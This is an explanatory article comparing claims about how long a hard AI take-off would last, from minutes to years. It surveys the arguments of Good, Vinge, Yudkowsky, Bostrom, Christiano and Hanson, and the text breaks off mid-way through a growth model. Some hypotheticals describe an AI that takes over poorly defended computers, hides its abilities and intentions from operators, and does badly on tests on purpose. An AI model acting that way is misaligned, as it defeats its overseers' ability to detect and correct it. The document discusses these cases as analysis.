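# How long would a hard AI take-off last? The claims, from minutes to months, and the evidence for them

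## What is a hard take-off, and between which points is its length measured?

An AI take-off is the transition from AI that is roughly as capable as people to AI that is far more capable. A take-off is "hard" if it lasts minutes to months and "soft" if it lasts years or decades. Those who expect a short take-off usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does more of the same work, faster. The length matters because it determines how much time developers and governments would have to notice and correct problems. Estimates run from minutes to many years, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they measure between different start and end points.

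The statistician I. J. Good described the idea before the term existed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make" (as quoted on organism.earth).

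Good had sketched a more concrete version three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, then spend a little more to reach "the baby Newton". They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Science would then advance explosively, far faster than ever before. Medicine, for instance, would make giant strides every month.

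These are rather loose claims about speed. Good gave no figure for the time between the first such machine and one vastly more capable. His argument requires only that a better designer can produce a better design. Estimating the length of a take-off also requires knowing how long each round of designing, building and testing takes, and whether later improvements are as easy to make as the first.

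### How AI systems are made

Good imagined a machine designing another machine. Current AI development looks different, which affects what "AI improving AI" could mean in practice.

A modern AI model is a huge collection of numbers. In a training run, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model does well at predicting text or completing tasks. A training run needs an algorithm (the design of the model and the procedure for adjusting it), data to learn from, and compute (the amount of calculation that the chips perform). Before the run that produces a released model, researchers spend a long time testing ideas in smaller experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that they never release. AI research covers all of this work, from the first idea to the finished model.

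Experiments cost far more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went on the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. The sample is small, and the figures measure spending. The final runs' share of the calculations is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Still, an AI that sped up AI research would mostly be speeding up experiments.

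A developer can get a more capable model by using more compute or by using it better. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. Suppose new methods reach last year's level of ability with a quarter of the compute, and the developer also doubles the compute it uses. Effective compute has then risen eightfold, because last year's methods would have needed eight times last year's compute to produce an equally capable model. The article gives a personal guess, not an estimate by Epoch AI as a whole, that the efficiency part alone grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

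Effective compute is a relative measure, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that any figure depends on the performance test chosen as the reference. It also combines several kinds of progress into one number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that an innovation might save a factor of two when training a small model and a factor of ten when training a very large one. The Epoch AI article describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ calculations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. New methods may also reduce the compute needed to reproduce old abilities faster than they make new abilities possible. *GATE* still uses the concept, as do major AI developers in their planning, because efficiency gains are too large to leave out. But a tenfold rise in effective compute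 does not make a model ten times as intelligent, so how steep a take-off looks may depend on which of the two is measured.

### The competing definitions

The most cited definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measured take-off in clock time, from a machine of roughly human level to "strong superintelligence". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which collects rival definitions, quotes his description of that end point: intelligence "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom also identified two intermediate points: "crossover", where the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement,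 and the point at which a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation.

On LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the argument, a hard take-off is one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft one takes years or decades. A six-month take-off is therefore hard by the forum's definition but only moderate by Bostrom's. The forum's end points are also vaguer than his. The take-off runs from "a certain threshold of capability", often human level, to the point where the AI is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation.

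Some people also use "hard" to make a claim about who takes off. In the hard take-off described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk writer most associated with the idea, a single AI would outrun everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson rejected that picture and expected progress to spread across many projects. But *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that Hanson also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months. Someone can therefore reject a hard take-off in Yudkowsky's sense and still expect enormous change within a year.

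Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined take-off speed by world economic output instead of intelligence. A take-off is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The definition is appealing because statisticians already measure output, whereas there is no agreed scale for "human level". AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looked for times when output had doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another, on sparse records, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. A fast take-off in Christiano's sense would be the first such case in about five thousand years.

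Christiano's "slow" is still very quick by everyday standards. An exchange in *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a simple example in which AI does exactly the work that people do, total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, since the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years before that, AI output was 1/81 of a unit, so the total had grown from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling. If AI output grew a little less than threefold a year, the take-off would count as slow. The word is also misleading because many people use it to mean "smooth". *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth take-off might even be shorter, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout instead of only near the end.

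Yudkowsky had a more basic complaint, that output figures would show nothing unusual until it was too late. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about the definition, he predicted that growth would stay near 5% a year until a sufficiently powerful AI suddenly killed everyone. The point about measurement holds even if that prediction is wrong, because output depends on regulation, construction and habit as well as on what AI can do. AI could therefore improve enormously before it had much effect on the economy. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, proposed another measure, based on progress in physical technology. It counts how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI could do all of their intellectual work.

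Recent forecasters have mostly gone back to measuring ability, with more precise milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with an automated coder, which can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. Next is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all AI research and makes human researchers unnecessary. Superintelligence is defined as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, beats the best humans by twice as much as they beat the median professional. Good (1951) had already treated coding as a threshold, suggesting in a review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines* that a machine would probably cross from inferior to superior intellect once it could do its own programming.

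The AI Futures Project sets a much lower bar for superintelligence than Bostrom does. An AI could meet the project's definition by being clearly better than the best person at every task, yet fall well short of humanity's combined intellect and so not meet Bostrom's. A one-year forecast for reaching the project's threshold therefore can't be used as a forecast for reaching Bostrom's.

### One set of events, three lengths

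An invented example makes the size of the problem visible. Imagine the following five years.

On 1 January of year 2, a developer finishes an automated coder, and its AI research speeds up to twice the pace that people alone could manage. On 26 November it has a superhuman AI researcher. On 31 December it has superintelligence, and its research is running at a hundred times the human pace. The wider economy changes more slowly because factories and power stations take time to build. World output is 100 at the start of year 1, and 104, 110, 132, 200 and 400 at the ends of years 1 to 5.

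| Quantity | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Superhuman AI researcher (26 November, year 2) | Superintelligence (31 December, year 2) | Five weeks |
| Research speed | Twice the human pace (1 January, year 2) | A hundred times the human pace (31 December, year 2) | One year |
| World output | Start of the first four-year doubling (1 January, year 1) | End of the first one-year doubling (31 December, year 5) | Five years |

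The events are the same in every row. A forum member who measures from the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher would call this a hard take-off. It is also a slow take-off by Christiano's test, because output doubles over years 1 to 4 before it doubles again in year 5. Two people could therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether the take-off was fast.

The starting point needs particular scrutiny because the early stages take the longest when progress accelerates. Moving the start one milestone earlier can therefore add far more time than moving the finish one milestone later. In the example, counting from the automated coder instead of the superhuman AI researcher lengthens the take-off from five weeks to a year, with the same finish. Tom Davidson, who built an early quantitative model of take-off, started counting even earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff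 Speeds* reports his prediction of about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The take-off to significantly superhuman AI therefore lasts about four years when counted from 20% of jobs, but a year or less when counted from 100%.

### Length and starting date

How long a take-off lasts is a separate question from when it begins. *Superintelligence 6* presents Bostrom's question as how long the take-off would last "if and when" human-level machine intelligence arrives. Good guessed in 1962 that the explosion would come in 1978, and by 1965 thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one. This is evidence against Good's estimate of when a take-off would start, but almost no evidence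 about how long it would last.

People hold every combination of views about when take-off will start and how long it will last. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* examines the case for an early start followed by a gradual rise ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do nearly everything people can). Someone else might expect take-off to start in forty years and last a week.

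If AGI is loosely defined, forecasts of when take-off starts and how long it lasts can be correlated only because forecasters mean different things by the term. Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind. A lower bar is reached sooner, and it also makes the take-off look longer because more of the progress comes after that point.

There may also be a real connection, though forecasters disagree about its direction. In the AI Futures Project's model, an early start tends to go with a faster take-off, partly because some of the same assumptions speed up progress both before and after the automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, was not sure this is right. If the start comes late, developers will have accumulated vast amounts of compute, and the first AI able to do the research could use all of it.

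## Who has predicted minutes, hours or days, and on what grounds?

Few people have given minutes, hours or days as the length of a take-off, and even fewer have meant it as a forecast. Several of the famous figures mark the boundary of a category or are details in an illustrative example. The arguments behind the figures matter more, because later writers on take-off speed have mostly built on those arguments or tried to refute them.

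### The predictions

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event "the Singularity" because existing ways of understanding the world would stop working after it. He wrote that change might come "in the blink of an eye", but did not say how long it would take. He asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the event, and answered that he had only analogies. The essay mentions hours only once, in describing a story by the novelist Greg Bear.

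Vinge's later remarks were more definite, but his estimates varied. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, rated a "very hard takeoff" the most likely outcome, again without saying how long it would last. He rated no Singularity at all the second most likely, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Vinge's (2005) slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, say a hard take-off would last "perhaps less than 100 hours" and come without obvious precursors, while a soft one would take years. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes a 2008 essay in which he pictured a research group whose experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. In an undated interview, Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?*, he said a hard take-off could take from a few hours to a few months.

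In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) instead compared the coming change to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared over millions of years. He thought the new era could bring as much change in decades. This doesn't necessarily contradict his earlier claim, since the decades may include what follows a take-off as well as the take-off itself.

Yudkowsky gave his shortest figure in a blog debate with Hanson in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). On 1 December he wrote that he expected a fast, local rise in ability, on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Ten days later he added that his core argument did not require such speed and would hold equally well if the take-off lasted two years.

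In 2014 Bostrom used "minutes, hours or days" to define a fast take-off, not to predict how long a take-off would last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he concluded that a fast or moderate take-off looked likely, which could mean anything from minutes to years. The blogger Scott Alexander was also illustrating rather than predicting when he described a month-long hard take-off in 2015, in which a toy AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun on 1 February.

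| Author | Year | Length | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | None given | First greater-than-human intelligence | A "Post-Human era" |
| Vinge | 2005 | Perhaps under 100 hours | Start of the transition, not defined further | Transition complete |
| Vinge | 2008 | Hours | An experiment succeeds | The world is transformed |
| Yudkowsky | 2008 | Weeks or hours, though two years would do | AI can keep improving itself | AI quickly makes advances that would take people decades |
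| Bostrom | 2014 | Minutes to days if "fast"; fast or moderate thought likely | Roughly human-level AI | Strong superintelligence |
| Alexander | 2015 | A month | AI as smart as a cow | AI building a ring around the sun |

Hanson estimated that, on Yudkowsky's figure, an AI that went from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. That is some sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week didn't sound right to him either, except perhaps at the very end. He expected people to spend some number of years pushing the AI up to a critical point. From there it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could build nanotechnology (machines that assemble things molecule by molecule), and by more after that.

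Two to six orders of magnitude is only seven to twenty doublings, so the "weeks or hours" cover the last part of a process that Yudkowsky thought would take years. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* similarly summarizes his 2008 position as between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts measuring.

### The step from ape to human

Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material. Their lineages separated only a few million years ago, and their brains have much the same gross anatomy, although a human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Yet only humans build spacecraft. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) concludes that a few final changes to the design of a mind may produce an enormous gain in ability. If AI has a similar threshold, developers could cross it without expecting to.

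Yudkowsky also used human evolution to argue against diminishing returns. Natural selection has no foresight and only tries small variations on what already exists. If better brains had become steadily harder to find, progress in the human line should have slowed. He saw no sign of that, since it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that a search for better minds meets no barrier before human level, and he saw no reason to expect one exactly at that level.

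Yudkowsky himself called the evidence for a threshold a "light suggestion", since a few million years is long enough for many separate adaptations. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) favours a cascade, in which one improvement opened the way to another. For example, better modelling of other apes might have led to better self-knowledge, then to language, then to politics, which rewarded cleverness further. He admitted that none of this necessarily applies to machines that people design.

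Christiano turned that last point into an objection. In a 2018 essay on take-off speeds, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss at length, he argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection was hardly selecting for it. When nobody has been working on an ability, a simple change can improve it enormously. AI developers constantly work on usefulness, so he expects them to make such gains along the way. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would jump when it finally set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

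Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees fail at engineering because they lack generality. Human brains evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet they could later design nuclear power stations without any new hardware. So a small step in the design of a mind can bring competence in a huge range of fields, and AI developers might take that step too. This is a fair reply, but it shows only that such a step exists, and developers may still reach it through a series of increasingly general systems.

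There is also a selection effect. Phil Goetz, commenting on the debate, suggested that conditions may have favoured intelligence only for a while. Any species able to study its own origins will find a rapid rise in intelligence among its ancestors, even if such rises are very rare, because it would not exist without one.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about all of this, his argument doesn't imply a take-off of hours or days. The change from ape to human took millions of years. Astral Codex Ten converts this to about one year of AI progress, because seven million years is roughly the same fraction of the 500 million since the Cambrian as one year is of the history of AI since 1955. The post calls this comparison forced. The ape–human gap is evidence that a large jump in ability is possible, but it provides little evidence of how long one would last.

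Vinge used the same history to get closer to a duration. He wrote in 1993 that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads instead of in the world. If AI outpaced people by a factor of one thousand, a century of human progress would take about five weeks. But that factor comes from comparing people with evolution, and Vinge gave no reason to expect as large a gap between AI and people.

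### Spare hardware and unread books

An AI that suddenly gained access to a large stock of unused computing power, called an "overhang", could improve without waiting for anyone to build more chips. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a thousand processors and would need another fifty years to make the changes to itself that it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents computing power legally. Yudkowsky contrasted hominid brains, which grew fivefold in five million years, with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

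The five minutes are the time needed to get the hardware. Yudkowsky guessed that, for an AI of middling design, 10,000 times the computing power might make self-improvement only ten times faster. In his example, that would cut fifty years to five. To get from five years down to hours, the AI would have to use its extra computing power to find better methods, then use those to find the next ones even faster. He expected this to happen, but the length of the take-off would then depend on how quickly each improvement led to the next.

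Bostrom also described a second overhang, of knowledge. A human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable. Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* wondered how an AI would have reached human level without already having read it. They were right to question this, because developers now train language models on huge quantities of web text from the start. A model therefore gets most of the benefit of that text long before it can do a researcher's job.

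The same objection applies to hardware. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) argues that any group with a promising AI would already be running it on about as much hardware as it could get, because it would make no sense to leave cheap improvements unused. OpenAI's spending on research compute fits this argument fairly well. The critique adds that extra processors help only if someone can split the work into parts that run in parallel, and that working out how to split it takes time.

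Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* offered two ways to defend the argument from hardware overhang. First, a small project might reach human-level AI on little hardware and then earn or steal much more. This looks unlikely now that the leading developers spend billions. Second, a discovery might suddenly make old hardware far more useful. The jump would then come from the discovery, and anyone making this argument would have to explain why the discovery would arrive all at once.

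### The last missing component

One explanation is that general intelligence needs several components working together, and an AI missing any of them remains weak. If developers already have all but one, adding the last would turn a weak AI into a strong one, possibly far beyond human level if the other components have become very good in the meantime. Yudkowsky's best candidate for the last component was the ability to do AI theory. He expected the real take-off once an AI could rewrite the field's standard textbook. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* remarked that if nothing happens until then, people might get years or decades of warning.

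Christiano doubted that technology works like this, because people who build something impressive have usually built a slightly worse version shortly before, and that version is usually fairly impressive too. According to passages quoted in the comments on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, he thought that when an important technology needed a key insight, somebody had nearly always found it long before, or found a weak form of it that others then improved over many years. He thought nuclear weapons were the best exception. They differ for physical reasons, since nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones and a chain reaction needs a large minimum amount of material. He expected self-improvement to follow the usual pattern, with an AI that is mediocre at improving itself arriving before one that is great at it, and already having sped up progress by then.

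Yudkowsky accepted that precursors always exist but denied that they have proportionate effects. He pointed out in 2021 that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their aeroplane, but those weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Similarly, nobody ran a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions the year before Bitcoin. Both men can produce many examples, but Christiano's seem to hold up better for technologies that many well-funded groups are already trying to improve, such as AI. Christiano still gave a fast take-off about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

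In Bostrom's version of the argument, a system has two subsystems. One improves quickly but contributes nothing to overall performance until it passes some threshold, after which the whole system improves quickly. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that this assumes what it should prove, and the objection is supported by a hypothetical example in which an AI performs as well as the better of its two subsystems. One subsystem starts ahead and improves by 1% a month, while the other starts far behind but doubles every six months. When the second overtakes the first, the AI abruptly goes from improving by 1% a month to doubling every six months, but it never improves faster than its faster subsystem. The AI's performance could double in a day only if that subsystem's performance was already doubling in a day, and Bostrom's argument contains no reason to expect that.

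Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold has the same gap. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite. Whether such a reaction grows depends on the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* points out that 0.9994 and 1.0006 look almost identical, but the reaction dies away at the first value and keeps growing at the second until somebody stops it. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. An AI might similarly go from improvements that die out to ones that each lead to more than one other.

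At 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations of fissions. The pile doubled in two minutes, so each generation must have lasted about a tenth of a second on average. If each generation had lasted a month, doubling at the same value would have taken 96 years. Crossing the threshold determines whether there is a runaway, but the speed of the runaway depends on how far past the threshold the process gets and how long each round takes. We can't learn either of these for AI from the pile.

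### Electronic speed and instant copying

Arguments from processing speed at least involve definite lengths of time. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. If an AI could think in rapid sequence instead of spreading the work over billions of slow neurons, it might think far faster than a person. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, retold by Astral Codex Ten, a mind running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would fit the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing into 20.9 hours. Yudkowsky asked why such minds should still take a year and a half, as the chip industry then did, to produce the next generation of computers.

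Copying would make AI researchers numerous as well as fast. Training a human researcher takes decades, but a developer with one AI researcher can start another on any free computer it has. In 2008, Vinge based his prediction of a take-off lasting hours partly on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that reached most of the vulnerable servers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003.

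Both points are evidence about duration, but with large conditions. Slammer was a finished program a few hundred bytes long. Its spread shows how fast software can be copied once somebody has written it, but it doesn't show how fast software can be improved. Vinge himself had noted a weakness in the argument from speed in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running very fast would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. He therefore distinguished "weak superhumanity", which is only faster, from a stronger kind that is better. Yudkowsky agreed that better thinking would matter more than faster thinking, but the Socrates calculation covers only faster thinking.

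The bigger condition is that thinking must be what limits progress. Suppose that researchers spend 90% of a project thinking and 10% waiting for results. Even infinitely fast thinkers would finish it only ten times sooner. *Superintelligence 6* attributes this sort of objection to the writer Kevin Kelly, who expected slower processes to hold back progress almost at once. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing, raised a related objection in *The Singularity* (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008). He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, so machines designing machines would never produce runaway improvement, though they might well surpass people quickly.

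Yudkowsky had another argument from speed. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and the project lengths that people consider normal all lie in that narrow band. He saw no reason why a self-improving machine's progress should happen to fall inside it, and thought it would more probably either stall or be over before anyone could react. In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, a reader named Phil objected that someone who refuses to make quantitative predictions can't rule out six months while allowing an hour or a day. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a keyhole without knowing the exact path of whatever must fly through it.

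That argument is unpersuasive because, as Phil answered, the machine is closely tied to human time. People do all the early work, and even later the AI depends on the human economy for its parts. The argument is also no more reason to expect a take-off of hours than one of two years, which Yudkowsky had put at about 10¹⁷ steps and accepted as fast enough.

### Programs that mastered games in hours

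DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later produced real cases of machines passing human level in days. In October 2017 it published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, the year before. After three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version by 100 games to 0. In December DeepMind published AlphaZero, which used one general method to learn several games. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of training, and a champion program for shogi, or Japanese chess, after about two.

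In 2021 Yudkowsky cited the original AlphaGo in support of sudden jumps, saying that it broke the trend in Go performance despite containing very little that was new. That is a reasonable point about jumps, and about how poorly a list of technical ingredients predicts results. The training times might also seem to show that a leap past human level can take an afternoon.

They come from an unusually favourable setting, though. A computer can tell instantly and without error who has won a game, and can begin the next one at once. AlphaZero's full chess run took nine hours, in which 5,000 specialised chips played about 44 million games. Mathematics and programming are fairly similar, since a computer can check many of the answers. Finding out whether a new idea for training AI works is much slower, because it often requires training and testing a model, and training a large one takes weeks or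 months.

AlphaZero also did not improve its own learning procedure, which people had written. After nine hours of training it played superb chess but was no better at designing AI. Christiano made the general point in 2018, in another passage quoted under *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*. He wrote that machine-learning systems typically go from "really lame" to "really awesome" within days of training, but that this is almost irrelevant to the speed of a take-off. It makes more sense to compare each finished system with the one its developers had before.

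By that comparison, progress in chess looks gradual. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so AlphaZero's four hours of training took it past a level that other programs had passed twenty years earlier. Progress in Go was faster but still took years. AlphaGo first beat a professional player in October 2015, two years before AlphaGo Zero appeared. The training times are good evidence of how quickly a fixed method can learn when feedback is perfect and plentiful, but a take-off also needs new methods.

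### Many small innovations, and Hanson's own projection

Hanson thought all these scenarios expected too much from a few insights. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. This is close to recursive self-improvement with people in the loop, and Engelbart was remarkably right about the tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, the tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools.

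His explanation was that good tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users. In 2010 he extended this argument to minds by comparing them to cities. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody expects a brilliant theorist to design a vastly better city from scratch, because cities work by getting a great many details right. He argued that minds also consist of parts that depend on one another in complicated ways, and so improve best gradually.

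Yudkowsky's answer was that Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. An AI that improves how it stores memories, for instance, has improved the system that will look for the next improvement. This difference is the strongest reason to think that AI might not repeat Engelbart's experience. But it doesn't establish how many small discoveries each round of improvement would need, and Hanson's case depended on there being thousands.

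If those discoveries are spread over many firms, it will be hard for one project to get far ahead of the rest. Hanson noted that information had leaked between competitors much more easily since the beginnings of farming and industry, so latecomers could copy the leaders. This is a stronger argument against a single AI outrunning the world than against a fast take-off, because the whole economy could accelerate together.

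Hanson forecast an economy that doubles within months, based on past changes in the rate of growth. By his rounded figures, published in 2008, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up nearly 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

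This forecast is surprisingly fast for the supposed moderate in the debate, but it is still much slower than the scenario he was attacking. If each doubling took three weeks to three months, the sixty doublings that he attributed to Yudkowsky's AI would take between about three and fifteen years. Hanson's method also has the advantage of using a stated calculation to produce a length, which the ape–human and missing-component arguments do not. But it projects a third jump from only two earlier ones. It also measures the output of an entire economy, including factories, so AI itself could improve faster. And Hanson expected the jump to come from computer simulations of human brains, a technology that has fallen far behind machine learning.

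Yudkowsky rejected the choice of precedents. He thought the relevant comparisons were the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and that farming set too low a standard. Hanson asked why anyone should accept those comparisons. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", because with enough analogies to choose from, each side can always answer one with another.

### A take-off without visible warning

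If Christiano is right that weaker systems will come first and be nearly as useful, people will see extraordinary changes in the economy before the most dangerous AI exists. Yudkowsky's objection that economic output may show no sign of the danger until it is too late applies whatever the speed of the take-off. He observed in 2021 that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little.

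An AI might also hide what it can do. Yudkowsky reasoned that an AI able to conceal only 95% of its intentions would do nothing suspicious, because its operators might catch it, but that one able to conceal everything would be free to act and might arrive "only 2 hours" later. He did not explain how he arrived at two hours. Astral Codex Ten gives a slower example, in which an AI with an IQ of 200 doubles its score every six months and needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to avoid attention for a year, so anyone watching economic growth would see an uneventful year followed by a catastrophe. Developers can learn more by testing their systems directly than by watching growth figures, but an AI that wanted to hide its abilities would have reason to do badly on those tests.

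A take-off may be visible to people for much less time than it lasts. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper about it in a third-tier journal, and the year it rises from 66 to 200, it transforms society. The whole rise takes about seven years at a steady rate, but most people would remember only the last year.

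## How do assumptions about self-improvement produce a length of time?

Calculating how long a take-off through self-improvement would last requires an assumption about how the pace of progress changes as the AI gets better. After an AI designs its successor, the successor might finish the next design in half the time, because it is cleverer, or in twice the time, because the easy improvements are gone. A little algebra turns each assumption into a length of time, which may be minutes, months or decades.

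### Effort divided by difficulty

According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's 2014 formula sets the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equal to "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve).

The formula is true by definition, so it is compatible with almost any take-off. Suppose the AI does all the work on itself, so effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows by the same percentage every month. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount every month, which is a shrinking percentage. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, the percentage increases every month.

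Bostrom described the two terms without giving numbers. He thought recalcitrance was high for whole organisations, potentially low for hardware (a project can buy more) and hard to judge for AI algorithms. He expected effort to rise once human-level AI attracted money and attention, and to rise faster after crossover, when the AI would supply most of the effort. The reading group's host objected that this account was too qualitative to show that anything unusual would happen, or even to distinguish AI from other technologies.

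The host also gave an example of how weak the feedback can be before crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is self-improvement too small for anyone to notice.

### The growth equation

Economists have a more useful version, which does produce numbers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI it can take this form:

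dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the training compute. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. Modelers usually assume a lower value, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses 0.6. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

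The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as A rises. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = c · R^λ / A^β

If β = 0, improvements never get harder, so a team of constant size keeps doubling efficiency at regular intervals. If β = 0.5, each doubling takes the same team 41% longer than the one before.

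There are decent reasons for choosing this form. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and a good idea usually improves efficiency by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that the costs of transistors and solar panels have followed a similar pattern for decades, although those curves relate cost to units produced, not to research. Forethought concedes that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect, and that a different relationship could overturn its analysis.

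### From human researchers to AI researchers

While people do the research, efficiency grows at a constant rate only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. Research effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) each time efficiency doubles, so each doubling of effort goes with λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is r, the returns to research. Researchers usually define r using cumulative effort, which is all the work done in the field so far, but under steady exponential growth this gives the same value, because cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort.

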